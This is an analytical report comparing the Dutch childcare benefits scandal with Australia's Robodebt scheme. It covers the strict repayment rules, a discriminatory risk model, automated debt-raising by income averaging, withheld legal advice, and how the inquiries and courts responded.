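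The next chance came in 2009, when the office was investigating agencies that offered "free" childcare to parents who paid little or nothing themselves. It asked the state attorney, the government's external lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. He advised lowering the benefit after assessing each case individually, and he saw room for some form of proportional award. He thought setting it at zero was also arguable, provided that parents could still show what costs they had paid. The office chose zero without giving parents that opportunity. It sought confirmation from the courts rather than consult ministers. The available documents do not show who made the decision.

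In 2012 a minister nearly abandoned full recovery for one group of parents. De Appelbloesem, one of the agencies offering free care, had gone bankrupt, and officials warned Frans Weekers, who held Snel's post two ministers before him, that many of its customers faced demands as high as an average annual salary. They suggested reclaiming only the benefits that were not yet final. Weekers wanted to go further and ask parents only for the contribution they had not paid, and on 17 December he approved a detailed plan from officials. Two days later the Council of State upheld a decision in a related case to set the benefit at zero. By February his officials were advising full recovery because, they said, the law left no other option, and he agreed. He testified that he had not felt free to depart from the law as the highest court had explained it. Collection began in June 2013.

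Legal experts disagreed about how much freedom the rulings had left the office. Marseille, a law professor, testified that he was convinced the courts would have accepted a proportional rule if the office had chosen one at the outset. Zijlstra, who analysed the case law for the committee, thought that after the first rulings the office had almost no legal room for a gentler policy, because the Council regarded the main elements of the strict approach as mandatory. These views largely concern different years, and together they suggest that the office could have avoided the rule in 2009 by reading the Act differently, but that every case it won made a change harder. Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, still thought the office had the duty to reinterpret the Act, because it could see the consequences better than a judge could.

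The fourth moment was at the end of 2014, during a case about another childcare organisation, De Parel. Tax officials told Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, that the all-or-nothing rule could cause parents serious financial problems and that they had proposed to Social Affairs that only the unpaid contribution be collected. Wiebes agreed and was willing to raise it with Asscher if the officials could not settle it. Social Affairs officials did not want a change, but Wiebes forgot about the issue and his officials did not remind him. According to presentations he probably saw, 87% of De Parel parents were entitled to nothing after the office had dealt with their objections. That figure was based on the strict reading, so it was a poor measure of how many had cheated.

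### Savings targets and political pressure

Nobody was ordered to be harsh at these moments, but the incentives favored harshness. From 2013 the Benefits department received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it earned the money back each year by preventing wrongful benefit payments. Social Affairs supplied €16.5 million of this from its childcare budget. Blankestijn, the department's director, reported on the target throughout his time in the job. He testified that the savings came from ordinary corrections, although the department called the plan the "Fraud business case".

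To meet the target, managers moved staff from handling objections to extra checks in the last months of 2018, which reduced the capacity to review decisions. The new director, Cleyndert, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks on her second working day, in December. An MP on Van Dam's committee recalled at a hearing that Donner's final advice had described the result of the business case as a form of "moral corruption". Weekers replied that such a plan does no harm unless people treat it as a target.

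Political pressure was most intense in 2013, when the media widely covered a Bulgarian gang that had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. Weekers visited the Benefits staff and told them he had had enough, and Prime Minister Rutte chaired a new cabinet committee on fraud. Late that year the committee wrote to parliament that deliberate fraud differed from innocent mistakes and that the government should act proportionately, but the tax office's campaign was already well under way. Rutte conceded at his hearing that the committee's emphasis on toughness might have made staff feel they could cross boundaries.

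Blokpoel spoke of "stomach ache" among colleagues over reclaiming an entire benefit for a small error, because officials on the tax side first asked whether an error was deliberate and usually just corrected it. Van Dam's committee found very little of this unease in the papers that went to ministers. Wiebes said he had read the 2014 note as a warning that the office was too soft. In the parliamentary debate of 19 January 2021, after the cabinet had resigned, one speaker objected to the idea that one man was to blame and argued that replacing a few people would not solve the problem (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021). The hearings support that view, since each minister and department held only part of the power to change the rule.

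### The Palmen memo

One official gave a clear written warning. In November 2016, just after the Ombudsman announced his investigation, the Benefits managers asked Palmen, their new coordinator for professional and legal standards, to study the CAF 11 case. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the office had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments when it stopped a parent's advance. Palmen submitted the memo containing her warning five days later.

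She judged the office's conduct reprehensible. According to the Tweede Kamer report of 2020, she found that staff had used the wrong legal basis for stopping the benefits, repeatedly demanded the same evidence, and left objections unresolved for two years. She asked how the office could have begun such an investigation without working instructions and stopped the benefits of 300 people. She advised the managers to uphold the lawyer's complaint, offer compensation, possibly through a settlement, and reconsider the department's procedures.

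The managers discussed the memo the next day. Blankestijn testified that they talked about what to do with it and not about its substance. They did not follow the advice to compensate, and decided that staff should examine each parent's case individually. In April and May they met González Pérez, who had expected to discuss the unlawful stop, but they asked for documents. A letter of 8 May asked for more information. The office had stopped these benefits as a group, but it would correct the decisions only one family at a time, under the same burden of proof that had worked against the parents before, so individual examination could do little for them.

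The memo then dropped out of sight:

- In September 2017 Wiebes told parliament there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm. Nobody had told him about the memo, and he later called his answer idiotic.
- In June 2019 officials mentioned it in a set of fact sheets for Snel. The reference was gone from the next set, and Van Dam's committee could not find out who had removed it.
- The Donner committee never received it. Cleyndert testified that the committee had not wanted the ministry to send documents on its own initiative.
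- The government's internal auditors received it three days before they published their report in March 2020, and did not mention it.
- Parliament received it in October 2020 without its most important passages. The government sent the full text on 4 December, after the committee had read the missing legal advice aloud at a public hearing.

Palmen's post was also weaker than equivalent posts elsewhere in the tax office. The committee found that legal advisers there had an independent position. Palmen could identify an unlawful practice, but the managers who had run it decided what to do with her findings.

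### The risk model

The tax office selected the Dadim parents for checks because of the childcare agency they used, not because software had flagged them. Separately, the office used a risk model to select applications for checks. This self-learning model used a few dozen indicators and derived the weight of each from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. From 2013 the office carried out more of its checks before paying benefits, and a computer system introduced in 2011 let it do this on a larger scale.

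One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in July 2020 that this made the processing improper and discriminatory at least from March 2016 to October 2018. Nationality also featured in the CAF work. Van Nispen's committee told the Tweede Kamer that staff had in some cases added names, addresses and second nationalities to their fraud tips, and that data had circulated freely within the tax office with no awareness of people's right to privacy.

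In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials who checked selected applications received no information about why the model had scored them high, and it described the use of nationality as racial profiling. An official who knew only that something might be wrong would naturally ask for everything, and under the strict reading a thorough search was likely to turn up an error that cost the family the whole year's benefit. Blankestijn testified that the consultancy Deloitte had built the model to predict a raised risk of errors or fraud, and Van Nispen's committee found that the office had confused errors with fraud in using it.

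The model affected which parents had to prove their case, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much they had to repay if they could not. In a December 2021 letter quoted by the committee, Van Huffelen wrote that people the model scored as most likely to make errors then ran a greater risk of a large correction, because the office applied the law too strictly. Under a proportional rule, a biased model would still have discriminated against foreign parents by subjecting them to more checks, but they would have owed only a small sum for a small shortfall. Poor families would still have faced the largest demands under the all-or-nothing rule without any model, because the benefit was highest for the lowest incomes.

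The committee concluded that the fraud campaign had hit single mothers, parents without Dutch nationality and parents on the lowest incomes more often because of its selection method. It did not investigate whether officials had used nationality in order to treat people differently.

### How mistakes became fraud

Van Nispen's committee had the widest mandate. The main conclusion of its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", House of Representatives, 2024), was that all three branches of government had been blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens. Legislation had erased the distinction between mistakes and fraud, meaning deliberate misuse of a scheme. Recipients were responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and were likely to make errors. Those who did faced a large repayment, a higher fine and being labelled fraudsters.

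A 2010 savings estimate shows how this confusion entered policy. That year's coalition agreement included a plan to stop benefits for three months in cases of fraud, and the government's economic forecasters had to estimate the savings. They added 29,180 recorded fraud cases in social assistance to 27,000 violations in employee insurance and multiplied the total by €3,200, the average benefit over three months. The government booked the result, €180 million, as savings. But the statistics office counted any breach of the duty to supply information as social assistance fraud, and the insurance figure consisted of violations, so the estimate included people who had filled in a form wrongly.

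The same pattern appeared outside childcare. From January 2013 the Fraud Act and its penalty decree made a fine of 100% of the overpaid amount the default in social security. Officials could reduce it only on narrow grounds, until a court ended the practice in November 2014. The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, repeatedly asked the Ministry of Social Affairs for room to consider how far a person was to blame, and the ministry refused. In childcare, by contrast, the front-line agency had chosen the strict reading itself.

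The committee warned that the underlying patterns were still in place and that the scandal could happen again tomorrow. The government still pays benefits in advance, so recipients bear the financial risk of a wrong estimate. The committee recommended abolishing the benefits system. Until then, it wanted a general proportionality rule in administrative law, a right to personal contact with the government, and a change in the law so that authorities could reclaim money or impose fines but would not have to.

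It also pointed out a weakness in the usual remedy, a hardship clause. Several Dutch welfare laws already have one, which lets officials waive all or part of a repayment for an "urgent reason", but officials and judges have almost never accepted an appeal to it. The lack of such a clause in the Awir therefore explains only part of what happened, because a clause helps parents only if officials and judges apply it.

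### What sworn testimony could and could not settle

Parliament's two committees could demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. These powers brought out the state attorney's real advice, the action item about the 20% and the full Palmen memo. The committees could also use the documents to check testimony from witnesses with an interest in their own account. Weekers and Wiebes, for example, both testified that a "layer of clay" among officials had kept bad news from them. The written record partly supports this, since the notes that reached them contained few clear warnings, but it also shows that both had heard of the large repayments and did not pursue the matter.

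Van Dam's committee had the power to demand papers, but it complained that the ministries supplied information slowly and sometimes incompletely. Ministries had kept poor records, and witnesses could not remember whether conversations had taken place. The committee had no mandate to examine junior officials, so its report contains much more about what directors thought of the rule than about how a caseworker handled a file with a missing signature.

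The inquiries also did not count how often each failure occurred. Van Nispen's committee had no complete list of the small errors that led to full repayment, and it did not know how often officials had departed from the 100% fine. The 80/20 ratio was a guess. The inquiries reconstructed the Dadim, De Appelbloesem and De Parel cases in detail, but a lawyer, a journalist or an MP had already brought these to light, so they are no basis for estimating how the office treated parents whose files attracted no attention.

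## What the Australian inquiries found

Robodebt replaced a written procedure, so the Australian inquiries, unlike the Dutch committees, could compare the old and new methods. Glenn's 2017 report contains the most detailed comparison.

### From the data match to the debt collector

Both methods started from the same data. The agency sent the tax office a file of everyone who had received income support in a financial year, and the tax office searched its records and returned what their employers had reported. Software ignored trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in a company name, and scored each discrepancy by its size and the time the person had spent on benefits. Glenn was satisfied that this process had not changed.

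Under the manual process, a compliance officer then opened the file. Sometimes a search of the business register or a conversation settled the matter, for instance when the recipient had declared wages from "Maccas" and the tax record listed "MacDonalds". A conversation could also reveal that the recipient had not worked continuously. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in every holiday break but whose employer reports a single period from the first day to the last.

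If the discrepancy remained, the officer requested payslips through a legal notice. A current recipient who ignored the notice could lose the payment, and a former recipient risked up to 12 months in prison. The officer could also compel the employer to hand over payroll records.

The online system, as it ran from September 2016 to January 2017, worked as follows:

1. **Match.** Software released the discrepancy into the system without an officer looking at the file.
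2. **Letter.** The person received a message in their myGov account, the government's online portal, or a letter at their last known address. They had 21 days to "confirm" their income online.
3. **Online form.** The screens showed the employer's figure, which the person could accept or replace with their pay for each period. The software accepted entries within preset tolerances and sent the rest to a compliance officer.
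4. **Default.** The software sent a reminder after 14 days without a response. If the new deadline passed as well, it averaged the tax figure. It also averaged whatever income remained when somebody could account for only some of their fortnights.
5. **Debt notice.** The software generated a notice of the amount owed and told the person to go online for details.
6. **Collection.** The agency deducted the debt from current benefits. It referred former recipients who had made no payment arrangement to debt collectors, and it could also take their tax refunds.

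| Task that staff had done | What became of it online |
|---|---|
| Checking the file for an innocent explanation | Dropped |
| Talking to the recipient before raising a debt | Dropped, unless the recipient managed to reach the right team |
| Sending a legal notice for payslips | Dropped; an automatic letter cited no legal power |
| Getting payroll records from employers | Passed to the recipient, who had no power to demand them |
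| Entering fortnightly pay into the calculator | Passed to the recipient |
| Judging whether the evidence was good enough | Software first, staff if the entries fell outside the tolerances |
| Deciding that only averaging was left | Dropped; averaging followed from silence |
| Deciding whether to add the recovery fee | Software, from one question |

The agency expected to carry out about 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17. If people missed the letters, their cases could reach a debt collector without any official being involved. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms G, used her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found the letters there after a debt collection agency texted her. She said she learned of the debt a few days before she gave birth, and that her baby was then ill in hospital. An official tried to phone her once without success, and on 2 December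 2016 the system automatically referred the debt to collectors. After she provided payslips, a manual assessment reduced it from $2,914.20 to $610.07.

By 27 January 2017, the agency had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system, according to agency figures that Holmes cites in the overview of the Royal Commission's report.

### The recovery fee

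The 10% recovery fee is the clearest case of software replacing human discretion. The Social Security Act imposed the fee when a debt arose because someone had failed to provide information about their income, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. The fee did not apply if the head of the department, or an official acting for them, was satisfied that the person had a reasonable excuse.

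The software asked whether any personal factors had affected the person's ability to declare their income correctly. It added the fee if they answered "no" or had not answered by the time the debt arose. Glenn pointed out that the question came before the person knew of any debt, so somebody who believed they had declared everything would naturally answer "no". An official reading the file might have seen that the person had declared the income and the agency had failed to record it. Government guidance on automated decisions warned against systems that prevent officials from exercising a discretion the law gives them. Glenn thought only the courts could decide whether this system did so.

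After his office raised the matter, the agency stopped charging the fee automatically to people who responded. The share of debts with a fee fell from about 71% before February 2017 to about 37% afterwards, according to the follow-up report by his successor, Manthorpe. Holmes objected on the more basic ground that charging a penalty meant concluding that the recipient had broken the law, which required strong evidence, but the agency had only an average.

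Automation itself was lawful, because section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act allowed computers to make decisions. In its chapter on automated decision-making, the Royal Commission mainly recommended safeguards, including a clear path to review and published business rules that independent experts could examine.

### The 2014 advice and the budget proposal

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, the Department of Human Services asked the Department of Social Services about its idea of using averaging. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

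The proposal then went through two documents that contradicted each other. The first, an Executive Minute of 12 February 2015, asked ministers for permission to develop the idea and disclosed Social Services' advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February. The second, the New Policy Proposal, was the paper on which a cabinet committee decided. By 3 March, a draft of it stated that no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging, and claimed that the new approach would not change how the agency assessed income or calculated payments. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

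Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped. The number of planned reviews was still 866,857, and the estimated savings had only fallen from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The old method could not have handled so many cases, so these figures are better evidence than anyone's recollection. Holmes also explained that changing the law was unattractive because Parliament would have had to retrospectively rewrite the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and there would certainly have been opposition.

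The agency ran a pilot in two phases in 2015, with about 1,000 people in the first and 1,600 in the second. Staff calculated the debts, but relied on the tax figure when nobody responded. In Glenn's summary of the results:

- 69.6% of the reviews produced a debt, and the average debt was $2,546.21.
- 40% of people contacted the agency after the first letter.
- Half of those who made contact chose to proceed with the tax figure.
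- About 2% appealed, which the agency noted was below its normal rate.

If 60% did not respond and half of the rest accepted the tax figure, only about one person in five supplied anything different. The agency therefore had reason to expect that most debts in a larger scheme would be based on averages, and the 76% it recorded in January 2017 is close to what the pilot implied. The 69.6% is weak evidence of how many people really owed money, because averaging could itself create the debt.

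Few people had appealed by the time of the pilot report, dated 25 August 2015, but officials had changed the decision in seven of the eight reviews they had finished. Most of the changes were slight, but in two cases the agency had already held the information that altered the result. The low appeal rate was weak evidence that the decisions were correct, because most people had not responded at all. Staff were already averaging incomes in bulk by the date of the report. Holmes found that the agency launched the full online system a year later without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual phase.

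### What the Ombudsman checked

Glenn opened his investigation in early 2017, after the press had reported many wrong debts, and the agency paused the online system in January while it made changes. In his April 2017 report, he found that the letters were unclear and that the agency had not tested the system enough with the people who would use it. He thought it was unfair to make people collect evidence from several years earlier when they lacked the agency's power to demand it. His eight recommendations included explaining averaging in the letters and using the agency's powers to help people who could not get records themselves.

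He based his judgement that the system could calculate debts accurately on three observations. The data matching was the same as before. The business rules, the instructions the software followed, covered leave payments, allowances and income-free amounts in line with the law. And about 20% of the people contacted owed nothing, within the range of 17% to 25.5% that the agency had recorded under the manual process between 2007 and 2010. He thought journalists were mistaken to call this figure an error rate.

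The comparison is weaker than it looks because the manual process closed a case without a debt after an officer had looked for evidence of one, while the online system did so only if the recipient produced evidence that there was no debt. If the recipient did not respond, the system recorded a debt, so the other 80% could have included many people who owed nothing. The online cases also came from lower down the agency's risk ranking. Glenn noted in a footnote that they might therefore include more discrepancies that were not debts, in which case an unchanged no-debt rate is a reason for concern.

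Holmes also had evidence that the system sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and that it counted earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Glenn's office had examined the rules, spoken to staff and investigated complaints, but it did not recalculate a sample of debts. He suggested that the agency recalculate a sample, including debts of people who had never responded.

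### What the departments told him

Glenn's report did not address whether the law allowed this kind of averaging. His office had asked about this, and two later inquiries examined the response it received.

Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which held that the agency could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given the chance to provide information and had not done so. The opinion cited no legislation or case law. The Royal Commission later concluded that the opinion was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. When the Ombudsman asked in February for any legal advice about averaging, the department sent the new opinion without the 2014 advice.

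His office pressed for earlier advice, and the department then supplied the 2014 document. The department said the advice no longer applied because Human Services had met the earlier concern by changing its plan to let recipients correct the tax data. Holmes rejected this explanation because the chance to correct the data had always been part of the proposal, and offering it could not make averaging lawful when people failed to take it. According to the Royal Commission's sealed findings, the department also withheld the 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that they had advised on essentially the same scheme.

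Human Services told Glenn that it had used averaging since the early 1980s. His report showed that this was a poor defence, because averaging had been a last resort, and even then the agency's manual had warned that the result could be wrong for people who worked only part of the year.

Holmes also held the Ombudsman's office responsible. Its staff had drafted a passage about the scheme's legality, and The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that nothing should have prevented Glenn from including it in his report. The Royal Commission thought his investigation had done "more harm than good". Human Services employees had considerable input into the report, which ministers and officials then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful whenever journalists, welfare groups or opposition politicians objected.

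The online system resumed after acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn's report. In June 2017 a Senate committee found that the scheme lacked procedural fairness and recommended putting the system on hold until the government had fixed this. Like the Ombudsman, the senators did not have the full legal record, and they had no power to order a pause. The government also used Glenn's report to defend the scheme against the committee.

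Most of the scheme was still to come at that point. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counted 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards under the renamed Employment Income Confirmation programme. An opinion from the Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful might have stopped many of these, although the government later disregarded other legal advice and might have disregarded his too.

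### Warnings from inside and outside

In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services about wrong averages, penalties for people who might never have received a letter, and debt collection without warning. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a frontline employee, became concerned that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, was being misled about the scheme, and emailed Campbell directly. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years after Taylor's email. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs programmes and that managers have a process for responding to what staff report.

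The outside experts whom the agency consulted had little opportunity to object. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on online services, had four days instead of four weeks to review the system. The DTA asked that its involvement not be presented as an endorsement of the changes. Glenn's report nevertheless credited the work with the DTA, and testing with 26 recipients, with making the system more user-friendly. Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national research organisation, examined the accuracy of the tax data. The Royal Commission found Data61's report of limited use because the data Data61 received contained an inadvertent error.

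The agency restored some of the human steps. From February 2017, any dispute over an assessment went to a compliance officer, the letters carried a telephone number, and people without payslips could submit bank statements. By 2019, if someone had not responded, the agency raised a debt only after confirming that they had received the letter and trying at least twice to call them. Holmes found that the agency had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. The new staff made the process less harsh, but people who could not supply fortnightly figures still got a debt based on averaged income.

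Manthorpe's follow-up report in April 2019 found that the agency had made significant progress. The share of debts that it reduced or cancelled after people contacted it had fallen from about 16% to about 8%. This could mean that the debts had become more accurate, or that fewer people with wrong debts were challenging them. Manthorpe was not satisfied with the letters, which still did not explain how averaging could affect a debt.

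His report also contains the best evidence on how many people take up an offer of review. The agency sent 114,653 letters telling people that they could have a person review their debt and recovery fee. Only 4,857 people made contact, and 707, or about 0.6%, asked for a review. Some of the others may have owed the money, and some may have moved, since the agency used ordinary post and email.

The Ombudsman's 2019 report again left out the question of legality. The Ombudsman had raised it in 2018, but Holmes found that Human Services persuaded his office not to mention it. Social Services had held a draft opinion from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, since August 2018, which advised that the agency could not determine anyone's entitlement by averaging employer-reported income. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

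### Why the scheme lasted

In her overview, Holmes attributed the scheme largely to motives. The government wanted savings and spoke of welfare recipients as a cost or a source of fraud, although the evidence before her was that fraud was minuscule. Senior public servants tried to please ministers, and some then hid the legal problem. She also blamed the bodies that should have checked the scheme, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal that heard appeals.

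Rinta-Kahila, Someh, Gillespie and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, gave a more structural account. Using public records of the scheme, they modelled how a harmful programme of automated decisions begins, sustains itself and eventually loses legitimacy. They drew on systems thinking, which looks for processes that reinforce one another, and on research into organisations that push past the limits of what they can manage. Their account fits much of the operational record, such as the untested screens and the overloaded telephone lines, and helps explain how a programme could continue when many of the people running it could see that it was failing.

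However, they published before the Royal Commission opened the departments' files, and overload does not easily explain the missing 2014 advice. An overstretched department might lose a document, but the Royal Commission found that this one had given it a false explanation. The two accounts probably apply to different people. Most staff worked in an organisation that could not cope, and a much smaller group knew the scheme had a legal problem.

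The Royal Commission had far more material than any other inquiry. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. It said it still had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it relied heavily on emails and briefing papers. These show who received which advice and when, and how drafts changed. The Commission had to infer what people understood when they read them, and the next inquiry disagreed with it on this point. The Commission also could not establish how many of the debts were real. Holmes wrote that some people had been overpaid, and that nobody knew how many of the recovered debts had been too small to cover the cost of pursuing them.

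A second Senate inquiry ended with *Accountability and justice*, a report by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs that called for a Royal Commission. The report covered the role of automation and the deliberate withholding of information. Government senators dissented.

### The Anti-Corruption Commission and Scott Morrison

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates serious corruption, and named them only in a sealed chapter. In April 2024 the body decided to take no action. After complaints about the decision, the official who oversees the body found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest concerning one of the six. A retired judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation, which a deputy commissioner led from April 2025. She held 35 days of private hearings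 and called the six and 33 other witnesses.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) made public what the sealed chapter had alleged and gave its own findings:

| Person | Post | What the Royal Commission had referred | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Knew that the cabinet paper left out averaging and the legal problem | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
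| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
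| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Involved in misleading cabinet; tried to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Possibly knew that the cabinet paper was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and it concluded that the admissible evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Withnell told the investigation that he had always known the proposal involved averaging, but that admission cannot be used in criminal proceedings. The commission thought that without it there would be reasonable doubt about his involvement and state of mind.

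The finding against Withnell also changes the account of what happened in 2015. Holmes had not thought it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. But if Withnell intentionally misled officials at Social Services, at least some of them may have believed it, and their department's change of position looks less like collusion.

The two inquiries also disagreed about Campbell. The Royal Commission inferred from her seniority and experience that she "knew of the misleading effect" of the cabinet paper and stayed silent, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It also found that she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a critical report in 2017. The later investigation thought it more likely that her deputy, Malisa Golightly, had done this alone. It found that the motive was fear of a leak, since PwC had already presented the same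 facts to the minister. The evidence for this was partly circumstantial and included Campbell's sworn denial, which nobody had contradicted.

Morrison had signed a minute disclosing that the law would have to change, but five weeks later he took a paper to cabinet stating that it would not. The cabinet handbook made ministers responsible for the accuracy of their submissions. The Royal Commission therefore found that he should have asked why his department had reversed its position, and that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask.

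The Anti-Corruption Commission separated this duty from dishonesty. A minister can be answerable for a department's failure without being personally at fault. The Commission found several reasons why Morrison might not have noticed a problem. Departments often disagreed about a proposal at first and settled their differences as they developed it. Ministers treated the final paper as both departments' assurance that they had dealt with every issue. Morrison was also not a lawyer, so he could not be expected to work out how the need for legislation had disappeared.

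The real conflict between the inquiries is over whether Morrison was entitled to rely on the paper. The later reasoning is weakened because much of the evidence it cites for how ministers treated such papers is Morrison's own testimony, which was uncontradicted but in which he had an obvious interest. The Royal Commission's reasoning also has a gap. It thought that if Morrison had asked Wilson, she would have told him that Human Services had apparently given up averaging. Her answer might therefore have falsely reassured him, unless he had also asked how the agency could still review 866,857 cases.

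Morrison had rejected the Royal Commission's findings when they appeared, calling them "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence" (quoted in The New Daily, 2023). The 2026 report supports him on corruption, but it does not show that the cabinet paper was accurate or that anybody checked the law before the scheme began. The Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations because it considered that the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's reforms of the budget process and of dealings with the Ombudsman.

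## What courts and tribunals did, and why their rulings did not stop the schemes

Both schemes allowed people to appeal, and in both countries an independent court had the last word.

| Step | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First | Objection to the tax office | Review by another officer of the welfare agency |
| Second | District court | First tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions |
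| Third | Council of State, whose reading of the law the tax office and lower courts follow | Second tier of the same tribunal, which published its decisions |
| Fourth | None | Federal Court, on questions of law |

People had to challenge their debts themselves, and in the Netherlands they had six weeks to do so. After that, an unchallenged decision became final, and judges in later disputes normally treated it as lawful. In Australia, few people challenged their debts, even when the agency wrote to offer them a review.

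### The strict reading at the Council of State

The Council of State's advisory division, which reviews bills, had wanted a wider hardship clause in the Awir. Its judicial division, which decides disputes, arrived at the all-or-nothing rule through its reading of two laws. The Childcare Act tied the benefit to the costs parents had to pay under their contract with the provider, and the judges took this to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid those costs in full had no right to any benefit. The whole advance then counted as an overpayment, and the judges considered its full recovery mandatory under article 26 of the Awir.

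There were reasonable arguments for this reading. The tax office had first sought it for customers of the free-childcare agencies, who had paid little or nothing themselves. Article 120 of the Dutch Constitution also forbids judges to test Acts of Parliament against the Constitution, and the Supreme Court has extended this ban to unwritten principles such as proportionality. A judge who believed that the Act required full recovery could not set it aside for being harsh.

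But the judges did not have to adopt the strict reading. The Childcare Act did not clearly require it, and Dutch judges may set aside an Act that conflicts with a treaty, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property.

Once the Council had settled the question, a parent could win only on other grounds, such as factual errors by the tax office, procedural faults (as in the March 2017 ruling on suspended advances), or the way the office collected debts. The tax publisher Nextens reported on a single mother of four who sued after the office kept refusing her a personal payment plan for debts from 2012 to 2014. She had worked fewer hours from early 2018 because, if she had earned a full-time income, the office could have withheld her childcare benefit and seized part of her wages. The administrative court in Limburg awarded her €6,500 for lost earnings, but this did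 not reduce her debts.

### The reversal of October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned both steps of the strict reading in rulings on the appeals of two mothers who each faced repaying tens of thousands of euros. One was the mother of five whose childminding agency had applied for benefits in her name. She had already lost before the district court in The Hague.

The Council now accepted that parents who had paid part of their childcare costs could have a right to part of the benefit. It also changed its reading of Article 26, holding that the article required parents to repay whatever sum the office reclaimed but did not determine how much the office had to reclaim. The office therefore had discretion over the amount, and the General Administrative Law Act, which governs dealings between Dutch authorities and citizens, required it to weigh the interests at stake and avoid disproportionate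 harm.

The Council sent both cases back to the office for a new decision rather than cancelling the two debts. Nextens reported that the office had to be less strict in special circumstances. The wording of article 26 had not changed since the Council had interpreted it strictly, but by 2019 the Ombudsman, journalists and MPs had made the consequences of that interpretation public.

A change in case law does not reopen final decisions. The ruling helped parents with pending cases and those who dealt with the office later, but parents who had already lost or had never appealed needed the compensation operation.

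### How the judges explained themselves

Two groups of judges examined their own part in the affair in 2021. One, a working group of the district courts, reported in October that most district judges had followed the Council's line, some of them with unease. A few had decided in favour of parents in early cases, but the Council had overturned their rulings. A district judge who thought the rule unjust could therefore expect the Council to overturn a ruling for the parents if the tax office appealed.

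In November the Council's judicial division concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Its president apologised to the parents. The admission carries weight because institutions have reasons to be lenient when they examine themselves, and particularly because the Council could have blamed parliament for the wording of the Act. The 2024 parliamentary committee made similar criticisms of the judiciary.

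The Dutch House of Representatives had also asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. In October 2021 the Commission said the Netherlands had strong democratic institutions and safeguards for the rule of law, but it found the shortcomings in the benefits affair serious and systemic, and attributed them to all branches of government. It recommended hardship clauses in legislation, better parliamentary access to information, and consideration of some form of constitutional review, which article 120 rules out. It also said the affair was not unique, and compared it with cases in Norway and Ireland where authorities had misread the law for years. The comparison weakens any explanation based only on software or the character of Dutch officials.

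### Changes in Dutch law

Parliament widened the Awir's hardship clause in 2020, and a further amendment wrote proportionality into the Act from January 2021. The office's power to reclaim less than the full sum no longer depends on the Council's interpretation. However, officials and judges may have such a power for years and hardly use it, as the 2024 committee found with other Dutch welfare laws.

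The Council of State widened the proportionality test in February 2022, in a case about a mayor's order to close a home because of drugs. Until then, judges had asked little more than whether an authority could reasonably have reached its decision. Now they may ask whether the measure is suitable for its purpose, whether something milder would do, and whether the result is balanced for the person affected. They look more closely when the consequences are more serious.

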